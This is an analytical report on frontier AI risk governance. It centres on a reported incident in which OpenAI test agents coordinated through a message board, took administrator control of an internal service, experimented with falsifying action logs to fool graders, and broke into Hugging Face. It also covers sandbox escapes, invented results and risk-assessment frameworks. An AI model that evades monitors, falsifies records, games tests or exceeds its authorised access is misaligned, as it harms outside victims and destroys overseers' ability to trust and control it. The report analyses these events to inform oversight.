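OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier. Agents began leaving messages for one another in May, and an internal team saw some of this activity around 26 May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the software service to communicate. The staff on duty advised that the test didn't need to stop.

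In early July the agents' activity crashed the service, and investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, the day before agents set up the new message board. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for responding to incidents hadn't understood how important the agents' communication was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as warnings the company missed or failed to act on.

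OpenAI's monitoring also did not cover the written reasoning of every model that had access to tools. It had focused on models that employees used internally and on the most advanced training runs. Several agents had openly discussed what they were doing, so a monitor that read their reasoning could have caught them. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

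That estimate may be right, but OpenAI made it after it knew what to look for. The agents had also studied ways to falsify the record of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found small tests of this in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, though the two accounts may concern different records.

The agents seem to have been trying to fool the automated scorer rather than human investigators, but the same ability could hide evidence from people. This part of the incident comes closest to OpenAI's 2025 warning that a model could undermine the tracking of all other risks, although neither report describes false records misleading another safety team.

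### Cyber, autonomy or misalignment?

The damage came from a cyberattack, which OpenAI first called an "unprecedented cyber incident". Five weeks later, OpenAI said in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models' actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks. CyberScoop reported in *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) that OpenAI had concluded alignment failed as much as security. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that such behaviour doesn't always fit existing incident categories.

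Without cyber skill, the agents might have tried to cheat but couldn't have broken into Hugging Face. If every step had needed human approval, someone would probably have stopped them. If they had accepted the rules of the test, they would have reported that some tasks were impossible. The attack needed cyber skill, autonomy and a willingness to break the rules, so it makes little sense to assign each a separate share of the blame and add up the shares.

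Classified by harm domain, this was a cyber incident because the victim suffered a break-in. The agents did it without being asked because they were misaligned, and they were able to carry it through because they were autonomous. A developer that recorded it only as a cyber incident might strengthen its sandboxes but neglect the training that had rewarded agents for cheating.

OpenAI also has some evidence that autonomy increased the chance of misbehaviour. Agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to take part in the message board. This comparison is closer to an experiment than the attack was, because OpenAI tested the agents at different levels of effort. But extra time gave the agents more chances to find the message board and more time to exhaust the legitimate approaches. The result may not apply to tasks that have an honest solution.

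The incident is harder to call loss of control in the full sense, because OpenAI could shut down its models once it understood what was happening, and Hugging Face contained the intrusion. But OpenAI didn't connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, so for several days it could have stopped the agents but didn't know that it needed to.

### Similar incidents

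After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said that its models had also broken into real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic said three organisations were affected. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed US government websites.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that Meta had seen models escape from sandboxes too. It also reported that AISI had recorded 19 unauthorised actions during cyber tests, including attempts to create false online identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the others came from Anthropic's Mythos 5.

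These cases make it unlikely that the Hugging Face attack was due only to one unusual OpenAI model. They are weaker evidence about effects across domains because most of the reported incidents come from cyber tests, where developers ask models to break into systems and often remove the filters that would prevent it.

### Which effects were measured and which are inferred

For each part of the risk, the evidence is of a different quality:

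| Part of the risk | Strongest evidence | Measured or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Success in biology and chemistry | One model's score rose from 74.6% to 78.5% when it worked as an agent | Measured for exam questions, inferred for laboratory work |
| Success in cyberattacks | Agents completed a real attack without instructions to do so | The ability is clear, but the effect of autonomy is inferred |
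| Refusals | Two agents refused none of 20 dangerous requests, while chatbots refused 23 of 30 | The difference was measured, but its cause is unknown |
| Unrequested attacks | Agents allowed more reasoning were likelier to join the message board | Measured in one cyber test |
| Number of human attackers | GTG-1002 handed much of its work to a model | Inferred |
| Failure of shared safeguards | Agents took over part of OpenAI's test systems and experimented with false records | It happened, but any effect on other domains is inferred |

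No row compares the same autonomous ability across biology, cyber and persuasion. A developer can reasonably plan for autonomy to raise risk in all three, but these results don't yet justify multiplying every domain's risk by the same figure. The biology results alone suggest a single figure would be wrong, since ChatGPT agent improved on literature searches but hardly at all on laboratory troubleshooting.

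### Why incidents can't show frequency

METR has collected 44 cases of agents inventing results, escaping from their sandboxes or doing things their users didn't want, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. To turn that into a rate, we would need to know how many tasks the agents attempted. The rate would be about one documented incident per 23,000 tasks if they had attempted a million, and about one per 23 million if they had attempted a billion.

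The same problem affects comparisons between models. Most of the 19 unauthorised actions AISI reported came from Mythos 5, but we can't conclude that Mythos 5 was more likely to misbehave without knowing how often AISI tested each model and under what conditions.

The number of known incidents also depends on how hard companies look for them. OpenAI found earlier cases when it searched old records, and Anthropic reported its own after OpenAI had made its cases public. A rise in reports could therefore mean worse behaviour, better monitoring, or both.

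It's not obvious whether to count incidents or participants. The Hugging Face attack was one incident with about 700 participants, who shared information and encouraged one another. Counting them as 700 independent failures would make the behaviour look more common than it was, but counting them as one would hide that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board joined in as the attack sped up.

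The test conditions also differed from ordinary use. When OpenAI later added the instructions and software controls from its products, the models' tendency to compromise systems fell by as much as a hundredfold in early experiments. But even a low failure rate can produce many failures if enough people use a model. If 1% of agents misbehaved in a test and the product's controls reduced this to 0.01%, ten million tasks would still produce about a thousand failures.

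## Who is responsible for a capability that affects every domain?

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, is formally responsible for accepting every severe risk from the company's models. Below that level, OpenAI mostly divides the work by risk category, so a capability without its own category may have no one clearly responsible for it. Laws in California and the European Union place duties on the company as a whole and let it decide who is responsible for a capability such as autonomy.

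### How each approach divides the work

Suppose a developer's new model can work alone for three days, while the previous one managed only a day. If autonomy has its own category, one team runs the tests, decides whether the model has crossed the threshold and chooses the safeguards, so everyone knows whom to ask. But the people on that team are probably experts in software agents, and they may not realise that some laboratory procedure takes three days and that the model can now complete it. The company's biologists would realise this, but only if someone sends them the test result.

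If autonomy is treated as a factor in every domain, the biology, cyber and loss-of-control teams each track it themselves. Each team understands the consequences in its own field, but work that would benefit all of them may not get done. For example, a system for monitoring long-running agents might take ten staff-months to build and save each of the three teams four. Together they would save twelve staff-months, but no team would gain by building it alone.

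Each team may also reasonably decide that a slight increase in its own risk is too minor to report, so the chief executive never hears that the model has changed in a way that affects every team's risk.

A developer can combine the two approaches. One team measures autonomy, each domain team works out what the results mean for its field, and a senior person has the authority to act on their findings. This depends on communication rules as much as on the organisation chart, because the measuring team has to send its results to the others and they have to reply.

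### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is well placed to see effects across domains. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, this group of company leaders approves the threat model for every tracked category and reviews tests and safeguards before each release that the framework covers. It also decides whether the framework applies to a model when that is unclear.

The group's power is limited, though. The chief executive or a delegate appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and makes the final decision on each release. They can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions.

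This gives OpenAI one clearly accountable person, but that person also has commercial reasons to release the model. The board can correct for this only if it learns about a problem in time. Employees have a smaller role and can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information, and report suspected violations.

The group may also lack up-to-date information about autonomy. OpenAI measures the tracked categories for every release that the framework covers, but it reviews its Research Categories, which include long-range autonomy, only periodically. If autonomy rose sharply between two reviews, the group could be judging a model's cyber and biological results without knowing how long the model can work alone. This is an inference from the published rules, and staff may include autonomy results anyway, since the report to the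 group is supposed to contain any observation that affects how to interpret the tests.

In its November 2026 account of safeguards by stage, OpenAI wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. This wording alone doesn't show that OpenAI has reduced the group's role. It sounds weaker than the 2025 rule, under which the group reviews every covered release, but the newer account also includes steps during research that might never have gone to the group.

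### Who holds the jobs at OpenAI

OpenAI reorganised its safety staff in July 2026. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, which was based on a Wired report, head of safety systems Johannes Heidecke told colleagues he was leaving. Saachi Jain was to replace him temporarily, and the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the aim was to give safety work an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches.

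An executive who runs both research and safety can stop a dangerous project quickly. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Glaese told reporters after the Hugging Face attack that staff could not proceed with training runs until the runs met the new requirements, however long that took. But an executive with both jobs also has to answer for the delay. A separate head of safety wouldn't have that conflict, but might hear about a risky training run later and lack the power to stop it.

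The dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team is partly about who sees the combined risk. Constantin says nobody disputes that OpenAI assigned areas such as biology and cyber to senior staff in existing teams, and she concludes that no single team now has the whole picture. OpenAI replied that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Jain, whom it called its head of safety. If so, Jain can see all three areas, although one manager with three specialists may have less time than a dedicated team to study how the areas interact.

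The three areas in OpenAI's reply are its three tracked categories. The spokesperson mentioned no leader for long-range autonomy, autonomous replication or models that undermine their safeguards. A short press statement may be incomplete, and Jain may supervise this work herself. Still, the list suggests that OpenAI assigns responsibility by category, and that a capability without thresholds may not have a leader of the same rank.

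The former head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, seems to have moved in the same direction. He came from Anthropic in February to lead the team, a job that covered the full range of severe risks. According to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, an Italian account of the Financial Times report, he will now concentrate on one of them, AI systems that improve themselves.

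### Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

Google DeepMind publishes much less about who decides. In the governance section of its April 2026 framework, it says that responsibilities are clearly defined at every level of the organisation, and that legal, compliance and safety staff carry out reviews and can escalate problems. An "appropriate governance function" must approve the remaining risk before the company publicly releases a model that has reached one of the framework's capability levels. The company doesn't identify that function, or any team or officer.

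It may well have a clear internal arrangement, but an outsider can't tell whether the people who review a model's hacking ability also see its stealth results, which belong to the other half of the framework. Someone would need to combine the two results to judge whether a model might break out of a test.

Anthropic has given more of this work to one official. The 2024 and 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversaw the whole policy and shared release decisions with the chief executive. The company's Frontier Red Team tests models in several fields, including biology, cyber and autonomy. Specialists in different fields are more likely to compare results if they work in the same team. But the officer's title doesn't show how often the specialists do this, or whether anyone has to write down what the combined results mean.

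In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute treated cyber misuse, chemical and biological science, and autonomous systems as separate research areas. It also had researchers working on safeguards and evaluation methods. This gives autonomy its own specialists. The institute can warn a developer about a dangerous combination of abilities, but it has no authority over the developer's decisions, including whether to delay a release.

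### Named risks and sources of risk in law

Developers can follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they are meeting their obligations under the EU AI Act. The Code distinguishes between risks and their sources. It lists four risks that a developer of the most capable models must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. A separate list covers model features that could give rise to such risks.

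Offensive cyber skill is on both lists, as a named risk and as an ability that can lead to others. Autonomy and the automation of AI research appear only as sources of risk. To meet the Code's requirements, a developer therefore has to take the multiplier approach and consider how autonomy contributes to the named risks, not just assess it in isolation.

The Code requires a developer to decide whether the named risks are acceptable, so someone will have to answer for each of them. It also expects the company to allocate responsibility for these risks from its board down to its operational managers. It does not require a separate decision on autonomy, and the company can choose whether to put any manager in charge of it.

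California's Senate Bill 53 treats autonomy differently. Under the law, a catastrophic risk must meet the minimum for casualties or damage and also involve a model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

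For cyberattacks, autonomy therefore helps determine whether the law applies. Suppose a gang uses a model to attack a hospital network and 60 people die. The attack would probably count under the law if the gang gave the model a target and left it alone, but probably not if a gang member directed and approved every step, because the model would then have acted under human oversight. Both cases would fall under cyber offence in the EU Code.

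AI research automation matters under the Californian definition only if it leads to one of the three kinds of event, for example by producing a model that evades its developer's control. The law also requires large developers to explain how they handle the risk that a model used inside the company gets around their oversight. They must have governance practices to carry out their framework, but the law doesn't require a named officer for each risk.

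### One model under OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 to meet both sets of rules. OpenAI said in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law, while the new document applies parts of that approach to its legal obligations. The two frameworks overlap but categorize the same capabilities differently.

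OpenAI's governance framework covers the same four risks as the EU Code. OpenAI places self-improvement under loss of control, and it bases its loss-of-control tiers on autonomy, the ability to deceive, and the potential to take unauthorised action. It also splits California's category of unsupervised conduct. Loss of control includes acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, while cyberattacks come under cyber offence.

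Suppose a model can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-protected company, help OpenAI's researchers as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would, and complete long software projects as well as an expert. It is poor at hiding what it is doing, so people who monitor its reasoning can follow its plans.

| Feature of the model | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
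|---|---|---|
| Automates attacks on companies | High in cybersecurity | Tier 2 of 3 for cyber offence |
| Speeds up AI research | High in self-improvement | Part of loss of control, but no tier mentions AI research |
| Completes long projects alone | Long-range Autonomy, a Research Category | Meets half the description of Tier 2 for loss of control |
| Can't hide its plans | No sign that it undermines safeguards in this way | Fails the other half of the Tier 2 description |

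Cyber is easy to translate because OpenAI uses almost the same wording for the High level and Tier 2, but loss of control is much harder. A Tier 2 model matches an expert at complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by people or programs that read its reasoning. A Tier 1 model falls short of expert ability and deceives people only in narrow tests that encourage it to. The imaginary model fits neither tier, because it is too capable for Tier 1 and too easy to monitor for Tier 2.

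OpenAI could put it in either tier. Tier 2 would be more cautious, and the company says it has sometimes treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had. Tier 1 would be easier to defend because it follows from a literal reading of the requirement to evade detection. OpenAI describes the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory except for risks from self-improvement, but they contain no test of AI research, so readers can't tell which tier corresponds to High in self-improvement.

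The consequences also differ. The Preparedness Framework ties specific safeguards to a High rating. The governance framework ties none to its tiers, but it requires OpenAI to reduce the risk to an acceptable level and document why it believes it has done so, including foreseeable conditions that might invalidate that reasoning.

Under the Preparedness Framework, staff would write a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report for the Safety Advisory Group, and the chief executive or a delegate would decide. Under the governance framework, OpenAI would produce a Safety and Security Model Report, which also serves as its transparency report in California, and the Safety Advisory Group would again advise. OpenAI refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how it decides on a release.

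OpenAI OpCo LLC is legally responsible for meeting California's requirements, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is legally responsible for following the EU Code. The Irish company's board oversees the risks for EU purposes, so it could have to oversee a risk that arose in a research team in California. Its oversight will be useful only if the board receives more than the finished report.

A model can become more autonomous after release without itself changing, for example if OpenAI connects it to a customer's payment system and lets it run for a week at a time. OpenAI says it will update the European report if new uses or integrations raise the risk enough to undermine the report's conclusion. It also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. Someone still has to notice that a new product feature has changed the risk, and the people who build those features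 may not work on safety.

#### If OpenAI used the model only internally

OpenAI would have to treat the imaginary model differently if it never released the model. The Preparedness Framework covers important internal agents that substantially advance what AI systems can do. The governance framework covers models released to outsiders and, in some cases, models used internally, but only for risks from getting around oversight.

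OpenAI might therefore assess an internal model for loss of control under the governance framework without assessing its usefulness to criminals. This is sensible if no outsider can reach the model. But a model might evade the company's oversight by hacking, so those assessing loss of control would still need the cyber results.

#### Astra under both frameworks

Astra, the first model that OpenAI designated Critical for cybersecurity, would presumably be in Tier 3 for cyber offence, because the definitions of Critical and Tier 3 are nearly identical. The governance framework has no rule about safeguards during development that is tied to Tier 3, so the stricter controls on Astra's development in August seem to have come from OpenAI's own policy rather than from its account of its legal duties.

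Tier 3 is also the highest tier. If Astra's successor is much better at hacking, it will still be in Tier 3, and OpenAI will have to find another way to show how much the risk has grown. Astra's tier for loss of control can't be inferred from its cyber rating, since a model can be excellent at finding security flaws but bad at concealing its intentions.

### Who would have owned the Hugging Face attack?

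Before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, several groups could have taken responsibility for part of the problem. The following division of responsibility is inferred from the published frameworks and accounts of the incident, and does not describe OpenAI's internal job assignments.

| Possible owner | Part of the problem | Why this owner might have missed the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber evaluators | Measuring how well the agents could hack | Cheating might have looked like a fault in the test |
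| Security staff | Sandboxes and the internal software service | They might have fixed the service without asking what the agents wanted from it |
| Researchers who trained the model | Its persistence and willingness to cooperate with other agents | They might not have followed a cyber test that others were running |
| Researchers on autonomy and undermined safeguards | The ability to pursue a forbidden plan for days | Their categories had no threshold that would have stopped the test |
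| Safety Advisory Group | The combined risk | It normally reviews results after a test, and the danger arose during one |

The Safety Advisory Group is in the most awkward position, because it relies on OpenAI's tests to judge whether a model is safe to release. If the test itself is dangerous, someone has to assess the danger before the results exist. OpenAI could have done this under its Preparedness Framework, which it can apply to a model still in development if forecasts suggest a severe risk. It is unclear whether anyone thought the research model that ran most of the agents was such a case.

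Under the Preparedness Framework, the cyber lead would have been most clearly responsible for the problem, because only a High rating in cyber clearly requires protection against misalignment inside the company. But that requirement applies to "large-scale internal deployment". Running tens of thousands of agents is certainly large-scale, though staff might not have thought of a benchmark as a deployment.

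Under the governance framework, the event seems to belong to whoever was responsible for loss of control, because the agents evaded their developer's restrictions and the rule about internal models covers that kind of risk. But the damage was a break-in at another company, which looks like cyber offence. OpenAI's two frameworks therefore suggest different owners for the same event.

A separate autonomy team might have helped, because it would have had a reason to study agents that worked together for days. But if it had tested the agents one at a time, it could have missed the cooperation that made the attack possible. Treating autonomy as a factor in every domain would have given the cyber team the same reason to study such agents. The biology team would have had no particular reason to look at a hacking benchmark, even though its safeguards might have relied on the same internal systems.

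OpenAI also had an incident procedure that didn't depend on these categories. The governance framework, published a month before the security alert of 27 June, describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan under which staff decide how serious an event is, notify the right teams and look for the root cause. A separate plan covers cybersecurity incidents, so staff may first have to decide what kind of event they are looking at. If agents crash an internal service, for example, one team might see a reliability problem and another might see evidence of misalignment.

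The law might not have settled the question either. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but most of the definition depends on death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the known damage at Hugging Face was far smaller. One part covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to bring out such deception. ExploitGym was designed to bring out hacking rather than deception, so the exception might not apply, but lawyers could still argue over whether the agents had deceived OpenAI in the sense the law requires.

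The lack of a clear owner was only part of the problem. The June alert reached people responsible for responding, and they advised that the test could continue. A named owner for autonomy might have made the same mistake. Since August, OpenAI has addressed this more directly by making a pause the default after the most serious alerts. If the June alert had fallen under such a rule, the test would have stopped while people worked out who should handle it.

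## Can one assessment cover the combined risk?

Assessors can cover the combined risk by tracing each route from a model's abilities to the damage, whichever risk categories those abilities fall under. Several groups have developed methods for this, but no AI developer seems to have published an estimate of the total risk that others could rely on. A developer that can't produce one can instead repeat every domain's tests whenever a model's autonomy or cyber skill increases sharply, which takes less work.

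### Probabilistic risk assessment

Probabilistic risk assessment became prominent during the Apollo space programme, and the nuclear industry also uses it. Engineers work out which sequences of events could damage a reactor's core and estimate how likely each one is. For a power grid, they can draw the generators, lines and breakers, look up how often each part fails, and calculate how often the whole grid will fail.

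An AI model has no parts that engineers can treat this way, and it may find a way to fail that nobody drew. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Their version of the method works roughly like this:

1. Assessors list aspects of the AI system, including its capabilities, its specialist knowledge and its affordances (what it has the means to do, such as run code or spend money).
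2. They trace pathways from these aspects to harm in society, and also work back from serious harms to the aspects that could cause them.
3. They place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, for example one for each factor of ten, and write down their evidence and assumptions.
4. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

This approach avoids much of the argument about classification, because assessors don't have to decide whether autonomy is itself a kind of harm. They list it once as an aspect, and can then trace pathways from it to a biological attack, a power cut or loss of control. Wisakanto and colleagues also want assessors to look for dangers that arise when capabilities interact, which they think developers' frameworks overlook.

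Looking for interactions takes a lot of work. A list of 20 aspects contains 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so assessors have to choose which to study, and under this method they give priority to the most severe outcomes. They also need people who understand the model, the relevant science and how harm spreads through society.

Broad risk bands suit the poor data, but they can hide the effect of a multiplier. Suppose one band runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 per year, and greater autonomy doubles the annual risk in each of three domains from 2 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000. All three risks stay in the same band, so an assessor who recorded only the bands would see no change.

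The main weakness is that assessors can't estimate the risk from a pathway they haven't thought of. To predict the Hugging Face attack, they would have had to imagine agents taking a hacking test and organising themselves through the service that supplied their software. Testing helps only partly, since its results are lower bounds.

### Scenario models

In a project led by the research organisation SaferAI, Murray and colleagues based their cyber models on complete attack scenarios. For each of nine kinds of attack, they first estimated the yearly damage without AI, using past cases and reports on criminal groups.

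They then used scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two sets of hacking tasks, as indicators of the risk. Experts estimated how a model with a given score would change each term in the risk formula and gave a range for each estimate. A computer drew many random values from those ranges and combined them to produce a spread of possible losses for each attack.

Once experts have linked scores to risk, a developer can enter a new model's scores and get a new estimate without asking the experts again. The calculation also captures the combined effect of several changes, which separate thresholds might miss.

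Collecting expert estimates takes a lot of work. Murray and colleagues had nine experts give two rounds of estimates, with a discussion in between, for one of their nine scenarios. For the other eight, they used language models in place of the experts, and one person checked the results for implausible values. A developer that wanted to use the same expert process for ten scenarios in each of four domains would need 720 sets of estimates.

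Using language models in place of experts may matter most for the strongest AI systems. In the scenario that both assessed, the models' estimates of success rates roughly matched the experts', but their estimates of increases in quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower. The gap in total risk grew as the hacking tasks got harder. We can't tell which estimates were right, but a developer that relied on the models' estimates would have reported a lower risk.

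Linking estimated risk to test scores also has a limit. Once a model can do every task in a benchmark, its successor can't score higher, so the estimated risk stops rising even if the successor is much better at hacking. A developer would then have to find a harder test and ask the experts to start again.

The biggest limitation for a combined assessment is that these risk models measure only the economic damage from cyberattacks. If thieves stole an AI model and someone used it to make a weapon, the assessor would need a second risk model for the weapon and a way to connect it to the first. Murray and colleagues don't yet recommend using their exact numbers for decisions, even about cyber risk.

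### Environment, threat source and capability

Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, wrote a framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2025 that analyses the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability together. The enabling capability is whatever ability the harm requires.

For example, a model that is good at hacking needs different safeguards when a criminal uses it through a public service than when it acts by itself on the developer's research network, but its score on a cyber test would be the same in both cases.

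The assessor therefore has to know where people will run the model and what they will connect it to. A developer can find this out for its own service, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it in an environment the developer has never seen. Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI have since written a separate framework for such models, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

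Shanghai AI Laboratory applied the original framework in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The lab tested models in seven risk areas and found that none had crossed the "yellow line", an early-warning level, for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. Developers have released much stronger models since July 2025, so the method is now more interesting than the result.

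The laboratory acknowledges that its list of risks may miss new dangers. The results also remain separate for each area of risk. A later edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), describes its changes under five kinds of risk, beginning with 17 difficult new scenarios for autonomous cyberattacks. The three-part analysis adds information to each area, but someone still has to judge the combined risk.

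### Thresholds for risk itself

A risk threshold sets how much expected harm is too much. For example, it might require the chance of an attack that kills a thousand people to stay below 1 in 10,000 per year. Unlike a capability threshold, it covers every route to the attack, including those that depend on autonomy or stolen weights.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish two ways of using such a limit. A company can use it directly, by comparing it with the estimated risk from a release, or indirectly, to set its capability thresholds. They recommend mainly the indirect use for now, because companies can test capabilities more reliably than they can estimate risk.

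Using a risk estimate directly to decide whether a model meets a limit is unreliable when the estimate is poor. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 and the company estimates the risk at 1 in 20,000, but the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The model appears to pass, yet the real risk could be as high as 1 in 2,000, five times the limit.

Indirect use also needs an estimate, but the company can make it in advance and leave a margin for error. Indirect use also gives the company a reason to move a threshold when another capability changes. Suppose biologists decide that a model would reach the risk limit if it scored 70 on their test, assuming that a person has to do all the laboratory work. If the next model can direct a laboratory by itself, the same limit might correspond to a score of 50, and a threshold of 70 would then be too high even though the test had not changed.

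Some existing thresholds resemble risk thresholds but don't specify a level of risk. A developer's framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) defines "risk thresholds" by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, wording that Meta used until April 2026. This definition covers more than a single skill, but it doesn't set an acceptable probability. Google DeepMind's cyber level is closer to a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm.

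Oxford researchers proposed in 2025 that developers share a set of risk tiers. A High rating at OpenAI and a level 1 at Google DeepMind aren't on a common scale. If shared tiers described the likelihood and severity of harm, a regulator could compare two companies even if only one of them treated autonomy as a separate risk category.

Shared tiers would require companies and governments to agree on how much harm is acceptable, and someone independent would have to check the estimates. The tiers also wouldn't limit the industry's total risk. If ten developers each stayed just under a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year, the expected number of attacks from all ten could approach 1 in 1,000 per year.

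### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's Risk Reports list the risks side by side. In the first full one, from February 2026, Anthropic gave each of its four threat models a separate rating:

| Threat model | What Anthropic fears | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | A model tampers with an organisation's systems or decisions and makes later catastrophes more likely | Very low but not negligible |
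| Automated research | Rapid progress upsets the balance of power, or combines with an AI system's dangerous goals | Very low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | People with limited resources gain access to them | Very low but not negligible |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Better-resourced groups make weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

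The company concluded that risks were low for each priority threat model and that its work so far passed a cost-benefit test for society, but it gave no combined estimate. If "very low" meant up to 1 in 1,000 per year and "low" meant up to 1 in 100, the expected number of catastrophes across all four rows could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.013 per year. That sum might count some risk twice, because the weapons ratings may include attacks that sabotage made easier.

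Cyber offence has no row of its own, but it can still affect the ratings because the assessments cover how well Anthropic protects its models from theft. Unlike a test of one model, the reports cover all of Anthropic's models, including those it uses only internally. They consider both the risk that Anthropic adds and the risk if every developer behaved as Anthropic does.

The sabotage row is the closest thing in the report to a measured multiplier. Anthropic gave priority to sabotage that could raise the probability of a global catastrophe by at least 50%. A 50% increase would raise a 2% probability to 3%. An assessor would also have to account for the chance that the sabotage happened. If that chance were 1 in 100, the sabotage would add only 0.01 percentage points on average.

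The ratings leave out another multiplier that could affect all four rows. Anthropic recognised that its models could help rivals build powerful AI faster, for example if rivals trained their own models on Claude's answers or if its success attracted more investment. It wasn't sure whether faster progress would increase the overall risk, and it fairly described this as a hard-to-analyse caveat to its low ratings.

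The August report again has a separate section for each type of risk, as Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes. METR reviewed two of these sections separately. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), it worked only from the company's internal version of the report, but for its review of the automated research section it also saw extensive private data. Anyone combining the two verdicts would have to allow for this difference in evidence.

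In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. A model can cross such a threshold while its risk is still low, because the threshold is supposed to come before the danger.

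Evidence from one section of an assessment sometimes affects the conclusions of another. In the September system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low" instead of "very low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had increased its uncertainty. A company that kept its cyber and alignment findings apart might have left the misalignment rating unchanged. However, readers still can't tell how much the incidents added to the total risk.

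### Guesses with and without numbers

Combined estimates often rest on expert guesses, and a precise result can make weak evidence look strong. Small biases also compound when estimates are multiplied together. If a company's staff lowered each of four estimates by a fifth, perhaps because they hoped to release the model, the combined estimate would fall by 59%, even if no single assumption was obviously unreasonable.

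It is hard to estimate AI risk without expert judgement because there are few past AI catastrophes to learn from. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* notes that the US nuclear regulator successfully uses expert judgement to estimate the risk of power plants. This precedent is encouraging, but the comparison is limited because nuclear engineers can check many of their assumptions against decades of operating records.

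Supporters of numerical estimates reply that categorical thresholds rest on the same guesses, left unstated. When OpenAI requires stronger safeguards once a model gives a novice meaningful help with a weapon, it assumes that less help adds too little risk to need those safeguards. That assumption depends on how many novices would try and how many would succeed.

A threshold still involves guesswork, as the reply argues, but that isn't a reason for a company to trust a calculated total. If the underlying estimates are wrong by a factor of ten, a rough threshold can still prompt useful precautions, whereas a total could be useless for deciding whether a model is within its limit.

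Publishing the separate estimates is more useful than publishing the total. Suppose one expert expects ten attacks a year with a 1% success rate, and another expects 100 attacks with a 0.1% success rate. Both predict 0.1 successful attacks a year, so they appear to agree. But the first might want to make each attack harder, while the second might want to reduce the number of attempts. Murray and colleagues publish detailed figures partly so that experts can find such disagreements.

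Estimates are also more useful for comparing models than for judging a single model. If an assessor overestimates the number of attackers tenfold both before and after a release, the error cancels out when the two risks are compared, so the assessor could still learn that greater autonomy had doubled the risk. The error cancels only if it is about the same in both estimates, which is less likely if the new model attracts a different kind of attacker.

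Like a number, a rating of "low" looks the same whether the tests behind it are good or bad, so every rating should come with a statement of how confident the assessor is in it and why. Anthropic gave such a statement in August, when it said it was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

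### Rerunning every domain's tests

A simpler approach is for the developer to repeat all its biology, cyber and loss-of-control tests whenever one capability jumps, before using the model more widely. A jump might mean that the model can work unsupervised for twice as long as its predecessor, or that it can break into a test network that its predecessor couldn't.

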